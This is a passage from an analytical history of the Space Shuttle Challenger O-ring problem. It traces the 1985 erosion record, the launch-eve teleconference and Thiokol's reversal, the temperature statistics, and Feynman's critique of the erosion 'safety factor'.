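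The Commission later calculated that if erosion in a field joint exceeded the prediction by the same ratio as on 51-B, gas would burn 0.225 inch into a ring only 0.280 inch thick. This was an extrapolation from one damaged joint and not a forecast, but it shows how little protection the field-joint limit gave if the primary ring failed to seal.

Mulloy waived the constraint for six flights, from 51-F in July to 61-C the following January. Nobody at Marshall told Level II about it, although NASA's rules required this. The Commission found no mention of the constraint or the waivers in any readiness briefing. It also found that none of Marshall's monthly lists of open problems from 1984 and 1985 had gone to Level II management.

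Thiokol's witnesses said they had not known about the constraint either, although the company's letters cited the number of the problem report that recorded it. Russell said he had not realized that this case differed formally from earlier erosion.

Headquarters knew about the burned ring. One of its engineers was in Utah when Thiokol found the damage, and three days later Michael Weeks, who had signed the 1983 waiver, received a memo about it. The writer blamed the 100 psi check and reminded Weeks that Thiokol had still not answered the request after 41-B for a seal review.

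### Critical, and safe to fly

On 31 July, Boisjoly sent a memo to Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering. The Online Ethics Center's *Supporting Materials* include the full text. Boisjoly called it a mistake to have flown "without fear of failure" while engineers looked for a solution. If a field joint's primary ring failed as a primary ring had on 51-B, he wrote, it would be a "jump ball" whether the joint held, because the secondary ring could not keep up as the joint opened. He warned that a joint failure would cause loss of life.

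In his memo, Boisjoly asked Thiokol to give a team the authority to work full time on the seals, starting with the field joint. He did not ask the company to stop the flights. Thiokol had formed an unofficial team on 19 July, but Boisjoly called it "essentially nonexistent." He feared that without a proper team, a flight and the launch pad could be lost. His manager, Jack Kapp, signed the memo in agreement.

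On 19 August, Thiokol and Marshall managers briefed NASA headquarters at its request. They reviewed every known case of erosion and said that the lack of a good secondary seal in the field joint was "most critical." If the primary ring leaked, the secondary might not seal the motor. They recommended reducing joint rotation as soon as possible and working faster to eliminate erosion.

The managers also concluded that flights could safely continue if technicians checked every joint at 200 psi, kept the sealing surfaces clean and met the requirements for squeezing the rings. The rings in every recovered field joint had eventually held, which supported this conclusion. But the 51-C field joints had passed the 200 psi check, and the conditions for flight included no minimum temperature. The managers also asked for more small-scale tests to establish "margins of safety for eroded O-rings," although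 NASA had been citing such a margin since March 1984 as a reason to accept erosion.

The Commission concluded that the history presented at the briefing was detailed enough to require corrective action before another flight. Mulloy asked headquarters to close the request for a review of the seals, by then more than a year overdue. Mission 51-I launched eight days after the briefing.

### The task force asks for help

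Lund announced an official task force on 20 August. Two days later Arnold Thompson, the structures supervisor, recommended thicker shims and a slightly wider O-ring of 0.292 inch as a temporary measure. In his example, the two changes together nearly doubled the squeeze on the ring. Some of the better permanent designs would take several years, he wrote, and flights continued in the meantime.

Thompson later explained to the Commission why Thiokol had not adopted the wider ring. Thiokol used the same rings in joints that it assembled at its factory and heated to 325 degrees while curing the insulation. At that temperature, a wider ring could overfill its groove. Arthur Walker, a physicist on the Commission, asked why the field joints could not use a different size. Thompson said some people feared that quality-control staff would confuse two rings of nearly the same width. That risk was real,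 but it seems easier to manage than a leaking joint.

At the end of August, Thiokol sent NASA 43 possible designs for the field joint and 20 for the nozzle joint. James Kingsbury, Marshall's director of science and engineering, told Mulloy on 5 September that the work did not seem to have the priority he attached to it. Robert Ebeling, who managed the motor's ignition system at Thiokol, began his 1 October report with "HELP!" He wrote that only eight to ten engineers were committed to the investigation and that staff in other departments were resisting. Three days later Boisjoly complained of a lack of management support and said even NASA thought the team was being blocked.

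Ebeling eventually told other members of the task force that Thiokol should ship no more motors until it fixed the joint. When the Commission asked whether he had raised this, he said he had, but "not to the right people."

### "Within experience base"

Eight of the nine Shuttles launched in 1985 came back with heat damage, erosion or blow-by in a field or nozzle joint. The table below shows the deepest erosion the Commission recorded in each kind of joint. The last column gives the description in the readiness reviews that followed.

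| Flight and launch date | Field joints | Nozzle joints | Description in later reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51-C, 24 January | 0.038 inch, blow-by | Blow-by | Acceptable risk |
| 51-D, 12 April | No damage | 0.068 inch | None found |
| 51-B, 29 April | No damage | 0.171 inch, blow-by | Closed |
| 51-G, 17 June | No damage | 0.023 inch, blow-by | None found |
| 51-F, 29 July | No damage | Heat only | No erosion |
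| 51-I, 27 August | No damage | 0.064 inch | Within experience base |
| 51-J, 3 October | No damage | No damage | Nominal |
| 61-A, 30 October | Blow-by in two joints | 0.075 inch | Within previously accepted experience |
| 61-B, 26 November | No damage | 0.039 inch, blow-by | No flight anomalies |

The nozzle-joint erosion on 61-A was deeper than the 0.070 inch predicted in February. It counted as "within experience" only because the experience base now included the erosion on 51-B. Erosion can prove a prediction wrong, as it did here, but an experience base expands to include any worse damage the vehicle survives. The label "within experience" also gave reviewers no reason to ask about the two field joints on 61-A, where gas had passed the primary rings with the joints at 75 degrees.

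Safety and quality staff were responsible for spotting such patterns. Wiley Bunn, Marshall's director of reliability and quality assurance, told the Commission that his organization had the data. He said it "just jumps off the page at you" if put together properly, but nobody had done that. At headquarters, the chief engineer was responsible for safety across the agency and had a staff of 20. Only two of them worked on Shuttle safety and quality, one for a quarter of the time and the other for a tenth.

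### Closing the problem on paper

In December 1985, Marshall asked Thiokol to close problem reports that had been open for more than six months. Russell had heard that the request came from Kingsbury, who in September had wanted the seals treated as a priority. On 6 December Russell wrote a memo with 17 reasons for closing the O-ring reports, including test results and future test plans. Four days later Allan McDonald, Thiokol's director for the booster motor, sent the proposal to Wear and acknowledged that the joint would not be fully fixed for some time.

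Russell told the Commission that engineers normally closed a problem after fixing it and checking that the fix worked. William Rogers, the chairman, asked why he had wanted to close this one while still looking for a solution. "Because I was asked to do it," Russell said. Robert Rummel, another commissioner, concluded that somebody did not want to be bothered with reviewing the problem flight by flight.

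Mulloy and Wear said they rejected the proposal because the problem was unresolved and had to come up before every launch. But the staff who ran Marshall's tracking system marked the reports closed on 23 January 1986, five days before Challenger's last flight. Mulloy called this a mistake. Because the system showed no open constraint, quality staff did not raise one in the reviews for that flight, and there was no formal waiver for Mulloy to sign.

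### The flight rate

NASA had promised that the Shuttle would make access to space routine and economical, and both depended on flying often. One early plan assumed a launch every week. In 1985 NASA flew nine missions and was aiming for 24 a year by 1990. It scheduled 15 for 1986, more than the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident thought it could have flown.

A shortage of spare parts was one reason. By the spring of 1986, NASA had received only 32,000 of the 50,000 items it needed to support 12 flights a year, and budget cuts had postponed further purchases. Technicians kept the Orbiters flying by moving parts from one to another, including 45 of about 300 parts that Challenger needed before its last mission. Horace Lamberth, who directed Shuttle engineering at Kennedy, expected the shortage to bring the program "to our knees" that spring, when no idle Orbiter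 would be left to take parts from.

Crews were running short of training time too. NASA had two simulators, enough for 12 to 15 flights a year, and late changes to a mission used up the weeks set aside for training. Astronaut Henry Hartsfield said somebody would soon have had to insist on delaying a launch because its crew was not ready. At Kennedy, some contract employees worked 72 hours a week or more. Fatigue contributed to a serious incident on 6 January 1986, when liquid oxygen drained from 61-C less than five minutes before its planned liftoff.

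Paying customers added to the strain. When the owner of one Westar communications satellite asked to move its launch from December 1985 to March 1986, NASA had to make major changes to the payloads of four flights. It could have charged penalties for such requests but never did. Managers at Johnson complained about late changes, and one of them, Leonard Nicholson, said the political advantages of accepting the changes outweighed the objections.

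The Commission found no evidence that anyone outside NASA had pressed for Challenger's launch. Scholars disagree about how much the agency's own schedule influenced its decisions about the boosters, but the pace of flights clearly affected what reviewers could know. They cleared 51-G before anyone opened the damaged joint from 51-B. On 15 January 1986, headquarters held the final readiness review for Challenger's next mission, 51-L, while 61-C was still in orbit. Mulloy reported no anomalies from 61-C and no major problems. Engineers finished inspecting 61-C's boosters on 19 January and found erosion in a field joint and a nozzle joint, and blow-by in the other nozzle joint.

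## 27 January 1986: the teleconference before Challenger's launch

High crosswinds at Kennedy stopped the countdown for mission 51-L shortly after noon on 27 January, and NASA rescheduled the launch for 9:38 the next morning. Forecasters expected a hard freeze overnight. At 2 p.m. the Mission Management Team discussed how the cold might affect drains, emergency showers and fire equipment at the launch pad, but nobody mentioned the O-rings.

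Wear, the motor manager at Marshall, had asked a Thiokol manager whether the company was worried about the cold. Ebeling heard of the question in Utah and called the seal engineers together. He later told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that they were adamant in their concern, because the forecast was far below anything in their data. Ebeling phoned McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at Kennedy, who got a forecast of 22 degrees Fahrenheit around dawn and about 26 at launch. McDonald asked the engineers to recommend a minimum launch temperature and give their reasons. He wanted Lund, the vice president of engineering, to make the decision rather than the program's managers.

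### Thiokol recommends waiting for 53 degrees

The main teleconference began at 8:45 that evening, Florida time, and connected 34 people in Utah, Huntsville and Kennedy. Boisjoly presented much of the argument about the cold. He said it would harden the rubber, reduce the squeeze on it and thicken the grease around it, so the primary ring would take longer to cross its groove and fill the gap. He compared this to pushing a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack.

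The delay mattered because the joint would be opening at the same time. Boisjoly told the Commission that his "comfort basis" for flying in ordinary weather had been the first 170 milliseconds after ignition, when Thiokol still expected the secondary ring to seal. If a cold primary ring sealed slowly enough, gas might not reach the secondary ring until after that period.

Boisjoly's main evidence was the blackened grease from 51-C and the 1985 bench test, in which rubber at 50 degrees lost contact with the metal. He later added in *Pre-Disaster Background* that the test plates moved apart at 2 inches a minute, compared with about 3.2 in flight, so the test was slightly easier on the rubber than a launch.

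Lund then presented the recommendation not to launch until the O-rings were at 53°F or warmer. This was the lowest O-ring temperature on any earlier flight, and nobody had calculated that a joint would fail at 52°F. Lund told investigators, "we just don't know how much further we can go below."

### The case for launching

Mulloy asked Joe Kilminster, Thiokol's vice president for booster programs, for his recommendation. Kilminster said he could not recommend a launch against his engineers' advice. Hardy, by then Marshall's deputy director of science and engineering, said he was "appalled" by Thiokol's reasoning but would not launch over the contractor's objection.

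Marshall's managers had good technical reasons for doubting the 53-degree limit. Gas had passed two field-joint primary rings on 61-A, when the joints were at 75 degrees, so cold could not be the only cause of blow-by. Boisjoly answered that the grease from 51-C was blacker and covered a wider arc. When asked to quantify his concern, he said he could not, and could say only that the forecast was "away from goodness" in the existing data.

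According to *Power to Explore*, Thiokol's evidence also included four motors fired on the ground at 47 to 52 degrees without blow-by. The engineers replied that crews had packed the putty in those motors in a way they could not use on flight motors. The reply was fair, but it left them with even less data on cold joints.

Two laboratory tests at 30°F were probably the best evidence for launching, because they dealt directly with how fast a cold ring could seal. In these tests, Thiokol put a full-size O-ring in a full-size groove and raised the gas pressure to 900 psi in 600 milliseconds, matching the rate in a motor. Mulloy told the Commission that the results indicated a ring would seal before the joint rotated. Under questioning from Ride and Walker, he agreed that the apparatus was not an actual joint, and that the coldest test he knew of with both putty and O-rings was a motor firing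 at 40°F.

NASA also had no launch commit criterion, a preset condition for allowing or stopping a launch, for the temperature of the joint. Mulloy objected to creating one the night before a flight, after 24 launches without it. He admitted that he might have asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. He said he meant that a 53-degree limit could ground the Shuttle for months, so NASA should be sure the limit made sense.

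To Marshall, Thiokol also seemed to be changing its mind. In February 1985 Thiokol had said that cold made blow-by more likely but had still called the next flight acceptable. In its bench test, the rubber had also lost contact at 75 degrees, so 53 seemed an odd limit. Mulloy maintained that Challenger would face essentially the same risk NASA had accepted since it first saw erosion.

Even McDonald could see why NASA questioned the 53-degree limit, but not why it would accept a launch below 40. Stanley Reinartz, who managed Marshall's Shuttle projects, had cited the motor's approved range of 40 to 90 degrees as a reason to doubt Thiokol's limit, but the forecast was below that range too. Mulloy replied that the 40 degrees referred to the average temperature of the propellant, which was then about 55. McDonald called this "asinine." He said the propellant insulated itself so well that several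 hours at 100 below zero would change its average temperature by only a few degrees. An O-ring near the outside of the case would get cold much sooner.

### The caucus in Utah

At about 10:30, Kilminster asked for five minutes off the line. Just before the Utah group left the call, McDonald asked them to consider Hardy's point that the leak check had already pushed the secondary ring into position to seal. Most listeners took this as an argument for launching, but McDonald later said he had meant to warn of the danger to the primary ring, which the same check pushed the wrong way.

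The caucus lasted about half an hour. Thompson, the structures supervisor, put a pad of paper in front of the managers and sketched the joint again. Boisjoly showed them the photographs of the grease from 51-C and 61-A. Each stopped when he decided he was not getting through. Jerald Mason, who ran Thiokol's Utah operations, then said they had to make a management decision. According to Boisjoly, Mason asked Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat." Mason, Lund, Kilminster and Calvin Wiggins, another vice president, made the decision without polling the engineers.

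Mason told the Commission that one fact had not come across clearly in the teleconference and came up during the caucus. In a test, a ring with 0.125 inch cut out of it had still sealed. The managers compared this with the 0.038 inch that gas had burned from a ring on 51-C. The cut was 3.3 times as large as the burn.

Kilminster came back on the line at 11 p.m. and recommended launching, and Hardy asked him to put it in writing. In a one-page telefax that the Commission reproduced, Kilminster wrote that Challenger's O-rings would be 20 degrees colder than those on 51-C, but that the temperature data were inconclusive for predicting blow-by. He accepted that colder rings would be harder and take longer to seat, and that more gas might pass the primary ring. But he wrote that the rings had been shown to seal with three times the 0.038 inch of erosion on 51-C, and that if the primary ring did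 not seat, the secondary would.

In its chronology of the evening, the Commission described the margin as "a factor of three times the previous worst case." This is looser than the telefax. The ratio depends a good deal on which damaged ring goes into it:

| Earlier damage | Depth | 0.125 inch ÷ depth |
|---|---|---|
| 51-C, field joint | 0.038 inch | 3.3 |
| STS-2, deepest in any recovered field joint | 0.053 inch | 2.4 |
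| 51-B, deepest in a nozzle joint | 0.171 inch | 0.7 |

When a commissioner later asked Mulloy what he meant by a wide margin, he gave a factor of two and a half, based on the STS-2 figure. The ratio of three was correct for the previous coldest flight, which was a reasonable choice in a discussion of cold.

### Why the ratio did not answer Boisjoly

Thiokol's test established how much rubber a ring could lose and still seal. Boisjoly was worried that a cold ring, even with all of its rubber, could take too long to get into position. Mulloy told the Commission that Thiokol had done its damage-tolerance tests at ordinary temperatures, so they contained no information about this delay.

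The delay also made the 0.038-inch burn an unreliable guide to the next flight. A colder ring would stay unsealed for longer, giving the faster burning that worried Boisjoly after 51-C more time to do damage. Thiokol knew the burn depth at 53 degrees, but the managers needed to compare 0.125 inch with the depth in a ring 20 degrees colder, which Thiokol did not know.

Kilminster addressed slow sealing in the other half of his argument. He argued that if gas went straight past the primary ring, it would press the secondary ring into place before the metal parts rotated. In February 1986, the Los Angeles Times article *Overruling of Engineers for Shuttle Probed* noted that this appeared to conflict with NASA's acknowledgment three years earlier that it could not count on the secondary ring. The argument works reasonably well for a primary ring that fails immediately. But a primary ring could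 hold at first and give way after 170 milliseconds, when the joint had begun to open. The secondary ring, made of the same cold rubber, would then have to seal a widening gap. This was close to the case Boisjoly had described at the start of the evening.

### Who had to prove what

In an ordinary readiness review, a contractor had to convince NASA that its hardware was ready to fly. Lund told the Commission that he noticed only days later that "the roles kind of switched." Thiokol's managers had spent the evening looking for a way to prove to Marshall that the motor would fail. "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work," Lund said. Boisjoly also said that the engineers had to show beyond a shadow of a doubt that a launch was unsafe.

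Feynman pointed out to Boisjoly that the engineers could never have met this standard. Five of Challenger's six field joints held, so any proof that all six would fail would have been wrong.

With so little data, the choice of who had to prove their case more or less settled the outcome. Kilminster wrote that the temperature data were not conclusive. Inconclusive evidence that a joint would seal in the cold was normally a reason to wait, but it became a reason to launch once the engineers had to prove danger.

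Marshall's managers denied that they had reversed the burden of proof. Mulloy said he had never asked Thiokol to prove that an O-ring would fail, and that Thiokol itself had requested the caucus. Hardy had said he would not overrule a recommendation to wait. The managers did not know that Thiokol's vice presidents had overruled the engineers. When Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed with the new recommendation, nobody spoke. Ben Powers, a Marshall engineer who thought it was too cold to launch, had told his superiors that he supported Thiokol's engineers "100 percent," but none of them told Hardy.

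McDonald, Lund and Boisjoly all described pressure to prove failure, though Mulloy may well be right that nobody explicitly demanded such proof. Cecil Houston, Marshall's resident manager at Kennedy, also noticed a reversal that night. According to *Power to Explore*, he told a Thiokol colleague he was surprised because Marshall was usually more conservative than Thiokol.

The Commission concluded that Thiokol's management had changed its position at Marshall's urging, "to accommodate a major customer." *Power to Explore* adds a commercial motive that the Commission overlooked. In December 1985 NASA had announced rules for bringing in a second supplier of booster motors, so Thiokol was about to lose its monopoly and had reason to please Marshall. But Mason said Hardy's and Mulloy's comments had made little difference to him.

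NASA had a similar exchange with another contractor the next morning. Crews had left water running overnight to keep the launch pad's pipes from freezing, and thick ice had formed on the tower beside the Shuttle. Robert Glaysher of Rockwell International, the company that built the Orbiter, told the Mission Management Team that Rockwell could not assure it was safe to fly. NASA's managers did not take this as an objection to launching, and the Commission agreed that Rockwell had been ambiguous. The Commission found that the ice had not caused the accident, but it criticized NASA for apparently expecting a contractor to prove that a launch was unsafe.

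### The dispute stays at Marshall

At about 11:30 p.m., Mulloy and Reinartz phoned Aldrich, the Shuttle program manager, to discuss ice and the ships that would recover the boosters. They did not mention the O-rings. Mulloy later defended this by saying that the problem belonged to his level of management and that no waiver was needed because nobody had violated a launch commit criterion. The lack of a temperature rule, already used to argue for launching, thus also became a reason not to tell anyone higher up.

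At five in the morning, Reinartz and Mulloy told Lucas, Marshall's director, that Thiokol had raised a concern and that the two sides had resolved it. Lucas was not in the launch chain and did not pass this on. Aldrich, Moore and Gene Thomas, the launch director, told the Commission they had not known of Thiokol's objections. Thomas said that if he had known, he would not have launched below 53 degrees.

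On the morning of the launch, the ice inspection crew measured surface temperatures of about 25°F on the left booster and about 8°F near the bottom of the right one. They did not report the readings because there was no launch criterion for surface temperature. Challenger lifted off at 11:38 a.m.

### The temperature record

After the accident, the Commission compared the joint temperature on each of the 24 earlier flights with damage to the field-joint O-rings. It found damage on three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above and on all four flights at 63°F or below. The 20 warmer flights include STS-4, whose boosters sank and could not be inspected, so engineers found damage on three of the 19 warmer flights they could check.

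This pattern was hard to see on 27 January, partly because the managers looked only at the flights with damage. The seven flights with field-joint damage had launched at 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75 degrees, which looks like a fairly even spread. The 16 inspected flights without such damage had all launched at 66 degrees or above. Without those 16 flights for comparison, nobody could tell that cold launches were rare and that every one of them had damaged a ring.

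*Power to Explore* gives another reason, which is that the participants combined data from the field joints with data from the nozzle joints, where damage depended more on leak-check pressure than on temperature. The counts below come from the Commission's table of flights and exclude STS-4.

| Joint temperature | Flights | Field-joint damage | Damage in either kind of joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53 to 63°F | 4 | 4 | 4 |
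| 66 to 81°F | 19 | 3 | 10 |

If field-joint damage had occurred on seven of the 23 flights at random, regardless of temperature, the chance that all four of the coldest flights would be among the seven would be about 1 in 250. When nozzle joints are included, 14 flights had damage and the chance rises to about 1 in 9, so that pattern could easily be a coincidence.

The 1 in 250 figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because it depends on a dividing line that the Commission chose after seeing the data. The leak check is another possible explanation, since all four cold flights came after the field-joint check pressure was raised to 200 psi. But 11 of the warm flights also had the higher pressure, and only two of those had field-joint damage. Temperature probably mattered, but how much it mattered at 30 degrees is less clear, because no Shuttle had launched with joints colder than 53 degrees.

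Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley (1989) tried to answer it in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle*. They used logistic regression, which estimates how the probability of an event changes with another quantity. They treated the six primary field-joint rings on each of the 23 flights as six chances of damage and fitted this curve, where T is the joint temperature in degrees Fahrenheit:

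probability of damage to a ring = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(0.1156 × T − 5.085))

At 70 degrees this gives each ring about a 5 percent chance of damage. At 31 degrees, the Commission's figure for Challenger's joints, the chance is about 82 percent, or roughly five damaged rings out of six. The statisticians then estimated how often damage to a primary ring would lead to failure of the whole joint. They put the probability of a catastrophic field-joint failure at no less than 13 percent at 31 degrees, and about 2 percent if NASA had waited for 60 degrees.

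These estimates are very uncertain. The 90 percent interval for the number of damaged rings at 31 degrees ran from about one to all six, and the calculation depends on the curve keeping the same shape for 22 degrees below the temperature of the coldest flight. Still, even a risk much smaller than around one in eight of losing the vehicle would presumably have stopped the launch.

### What the engineers could have shown

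Edward Tufte, a specialist in the display of data, argued in *Visual Explanations* (1997) that Thiokol's engineers had reached the right conclusion but presented it badly. None of their 13 charts showed both temperature and damage for every flight. Tufte drew the graph he thought they should have shown, plotting a damage score for each flight against temperature, on a scale that extended down to the launch forecast. The graph shows worse damage at lower temperatures, and the forecast was far colder than the temperature for any earlier flight.

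Wade Robison, Boisjoly and two colleagues replied in *Representation and Misrepresentation* (2002). They argued that the engineers lacked the temperature data to draw such a graph that night, and that Tufte had mixed O-ring temperatures with air temperatures. They also objected that his damage score combined erosion with blow-by, although the engineers' argument was about blow-by.

The flight record supports them on this last point. Gas had passed a field-joint primary ring on only two flights, 51-C at 53 degrees and 61-A at 75. A graph of this blow-by alone would have had one cold point and one warm one, and the teleconference participants were already arguing about both flights. Engineers also had no ready-made file of O-ring temperatures. They had calculated the 53 degrees for 51-C only after they found the damage.

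Tufte's criticism is more convincing if it applies to the whole year after 51-C and to Marshall as well as Thiokol. Somebody could have calculated the temperatures for all the flights and separated the two kinds of joint in that time, but *Power to Explore* reports that nobody at either organization did. It also reports that before the August 1985 briefing at headquarters, Marshall apparently told Thiokol to delete a sentence saying that low temperatures made the sealing problem worse. That September, Boisjoly's team asked for more tests of how cold rubber springs back. On 13 January 1986, Boisjoly noted in his log that the tests were now scheduled for later that month.

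## 1986: Feynman's objection to calling erosion a safety factor

On the night before the launch, Thiokol's managers took comfort from a test in which a ring had sealed with 0.125 inch of rubber missing, about three times as much as gas had burned from the worst ring on 51-C. Feynman wrote in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, which the Commission printed as Appendix F of its report, that this ratio did not measure safety.

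Feynman had heard the managers' reasoning within two weeks of the accident, when Michael Weeks briefed him on the seals at NASA headquarters. In a lecture the following year, Feynman (1987) recalled that the recommendations on the briefing's last page seemed to contradict each other. As in August 1985, they described the field joint's poor backup seal as critical but also said that analysis showed it was safe to keep flying. When Feynman asked what analysis this was, he learned that it was a computer model of how much rubber would burn. He did not believe anyone could calculate that for such a complicated joint.

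### The cracked bridge

Feynman imagined a new bridge built to bear three times its expected load. If the expected load cracked a beam one third of the way through, somebody could point out that the crack would have to be three times as deep to break the beam. Feynman answered that the bridge had "no safety factor at all," even though it was still standing, because the expected load was not supposed to damage it.

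The comparison with the booster depends on the undisputed fact that the designers expected no erosion. At a hearing of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident on 2 May 1986, Eugene Covert, an aeronautical engineer, asked Mulloy whether accepting erosion had meant departing from the original safety margins. Mulloy said it had, and that his office had treated the erosion as an anomaly.

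Erosion alone shows only that the joint was not working as its designers intended. A bridge with a cracked beam might stand for years, and inspectors could measure the crack and learn how fast it was growing. Feynman argued next that NASA had no such knowledge of the O-rings. Gas burned some rings but not others on the same flight, and the depth of the burns varied from one flight to the next. If engineers could not explain why a burn had stopped at 0.038 inch, they had no good reason to expect the next one to stop before 0.125 inch.

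Feynman concluded that a safe return was weak evidence about the next launch. He compared the managers' reasoning to Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot gives little assurance about the second. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident also used the comparison, and found in *An Accident Rooted in History* that NASA and Thiokol had accepted a growing risk apparently because they "got away with it last time."

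The comparison to Russian roulette is somewhat unfair, because a player learns nothing about the gun by surviving, whereas Thiokol's engineers measured the rings after each flight and tested damaged ones. Mulloy had made this point to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident in February, saying that they knew why the rings eroded and how deep the erosion could go, and had tested how much of it a ring could withstand.

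At the May hearing, Feynman asked Mulloy about 51-C, on which many of the seals had no erosion at all. Feynman said that every ring might by chance have come back nearly clean, and the next flight might then have had a lot of erosion. He asked why a successful flight meant that the next variation would not be bigger. Mulloy cited Thiokol's calculation that 0.090 inch was the most erosion physically possible in a ring that sealed.

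If Mulloy was right, the next burn could be worse than the last but could not exceed 0.090 inch, and the managers were relying on more than luck. The dispute therefore depended on how reliable that limit was. Mulloy weakened his case by also describing the putty's ability to hold back pressure as unpredictable, since holes in the putty determined where the gas went and how hard it struck.

### A formula that missed its own data

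Thiokol's model had two parts. The engineers first calculated how much heat a jet of gas would deliver at the point where it hit the rubber. Feynman had no great objection to this part, which used reasonable physics. To get from heat to lost rubber, they used a formula suggested by data on a similar material:

erosion depth = constant × heat^0.58

The engineers got the exponent 0.58 from their data, not from a theory of how rubber burns. The points seemed to lie along a straight line when plotted on logarithmic scales, and 0.58 was the slope that fitted best. The engineers adjusted other numbers until the model agreed with the erosion they had seen, which went about a third of the way to the center of the ring.

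Because the formula's exponent is below 1, an error in the heat causes a proportionally smaller error in the predicted erosion. If the jet delivers twice the expected heat, the predicted erosion rises by only about half, since 2^0.58 is roughly 1.5. But according to Feynman, some of the data points behind the curve were twice as high as the curve and others half as high, so an actual burn could be twice as deep as predicted even if the engineers had calculated the heat correctly.

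Twice the original prediction of 0.090 inch is 0.180 inch, and twice the 0.070 inch that Thiokol later predicted for nozzle joints is 0.140 inch. Both are deeper than 0.125 inch, the deepest damage with which Thiokol had shown that a ring could seal. If the formula's error was no larger than those already in its own data, erosion could still have been deeper than any damage the company had tested.

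Mulloy partly answered the objection by describing 0.090 inch as a conservative estimate. If Thiokol had assumed an unusually bad combination of conditions, most real burns would be shallower than predicted, which would allow for some of the scatter. He also said that engineers had checked the model against a test fixture and found that it agreed fairly well. No ring known to have sealed in flight burned deeper than 0.090 inch. The revised figure did less well, because on 61-A gas burned 0.075 inch into a nozzle-joint ring without getting past it.

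At a hearing of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, Feynman asked Mulloy how accurate the model was, and Mulloy could not give a percentage. Feynman then told him about the factor-of-two uncertainty in the original data. Mulloy said he had not been aware of it, though he had been presenting the predicted maximum at readiness reviews for two years. In his essay, Feynman objected less to the curve fitting itself than to trusting its result, writing, "There is nothing much so wrong with this as believing the answer!"

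Keel then brought up the 0.171-inch burn from 51-B, nearly double the original prediction. Its agreement with Feynman's factor of two was probably a coincidence, because the model did not cover a ring that never sealed. Mulloy insisted that the model was "absolutely correct" for a ring that seals. Keel objected that any model had to contain uncertainty, and Mulloy withdrew the word "absolutely".

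Thiokol responded to 51-B by extending the model to rings that failed to seal. The new version gave a worst case of 0.075 inch of erosion on the secondary ring, compared with the 0.032 inch that engineers had found. When Ride asked, Mulloy said he considered 0.075 inch acceptable. Keel was surprised that Mulloy had gone straight back to the analysis for reassurance after a burn much worse than its worst case. Mulloy replied that they had run more tests and widened the model for that reason. His reply is reasonable, but NASA was still relying on the backup ring.

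### Four ratios from one record

Robert Hotz, a commissioner who had edited an aviation magazine, suggested to Mulloy that he had loosened his standard for a safe flight as the erosion increased. Hotz said that whenever a burn exceeded the expected maximum, NASA decided that it could tolerate that too and still had a margin left. Mulloy agreed that this was true of the ring that had not sealed, but said the higher leak-check pressure had also been part of the reasoning.

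Hotz then asked Mulloy to quantify the "wide margin" he kept mentioning. Mulloy gave his factor of two and a half, based on STS-2. Keel reminded him that his own readiness reviews had relied on a much smaller margin, the five and a half percent between 0.090 and 0.095 inch, and Mulloy accepted that figure as well.

He had not made an arithmetical mistake in either case. The same set of measurements supports at least four answers:

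| Calculation | Result | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| 0.125 ÷ 0.038 | 3.3 | Deepest damage shown to seal, and the deepest burn on 51-C |
| 0.125 ÷ 0.053 | 2.4 | Deepest damage shown to seal, and the deepest burn in any recovered field joint |
| 0.095 ÷ 0.090 | 1.06 | Damage shown to seal in the test cited in 1984, and the predicted maximum |
| 0.125 ÷ 0.171 | 0.7 | Deepest damage shown to seal, and the deepest burn in a nozzle joint |

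The result of 1.06 is the closest to a real safety factor, because the 0.090 figure was an attempt to predict the worst erosion that could happen. The burns of 0.038 and 0.053 inch were only the deepest so far on one flight or in one kind of joint. If Mulloy had used the 0.090 figure with the later test result, he would have got 0.125 ÷ 0.090, or about 1.4. That is higher, but still less than the factor of two by which the formula could be wrong.

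Mulloy could fairly have objected to the 0.7 figure because it came from a nozzle joint, where the backup ring was better placed to seal. The other choices are defensible too, but a safety factor should not depend so heavily on which past flight someone picks.

Feynman's account of the test is not quite accurate. He wrote that a ring failed only when engineers cut it as deep as its radius, which would be 0.140 inch. The ring in Thiokol's test had lost 0.125 inch and still sealed, so the test did not establish the depth at which a ring would fail. The true ratio for 51-C could have been higher than 3.3. A higher ratio would not have helped the managers much, because they did not know the other number in it, the depth of the next burn. Feynman also put the phrase "a safety factor of three" in quotation marks without saying who had used it.

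### What 24 safe flights could show

Managers justified flying by citing both the erosion figures and the earlier flights that had returned safely. A short calculation shows the limits of the flight record as evidence. If each flight independently has the same chance p of losing the vehicle, the chance that n flights in a row return safely is (1 − p)^n.

If p is large, a long unbroken run is unlikely. A common convention is to rule out any value of p so high that the run would have happened less than 5 percent of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the highest value that remains:

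95% upper bound on the loss rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For the 24 flights before Challenger's last, the bound is about 12 percent. Even with an average of one loss in every eight or nine flights, the Shuttle could have completed all 24 without extraordinary luck.

Twelve percent is an upper bound, not a best estimate. Engineers also had ground tests and an understanding of how the parts worked, which could justify a lower estimate. But safe landings alone could not justify a much lower one, because NASA would have needed about 300 flights without a loss to bring the bound down to 1 percent.

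The formula also assumes that the flights were alike, but leak-check pressures and temperatures at the booster joints varied. Technicians had leak-checked the field joints at 200 psi on only 15 of the 24 flights, and counting only those flights raises the bound to 18 percent. Only four flights had joints at 63 degrees Fahrenheit or below, which gives a bound of 53 percent. No flight had joints colder than 53 degrees, so for a launch at 31 degrees, n is zero and past success puts no limit on the risk.

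Counting only losses also leaves out some of the best evidence, because a flight that returned with a burned primary ring counts the same in the formula as one that returned undamaged. Feynman argued that if the chance of failure was not extremely small, trouble and near failures ought to appear within a reasonable number of flights. They had appeared, and he thought they warned of a risk that was not so small. Managers had read the same flights as proof that the joint could withstand the damage.

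### From 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000

Feynman found that working engineers at NASA and its contractors put the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew at around 1 in 100, while managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, he pointed out, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

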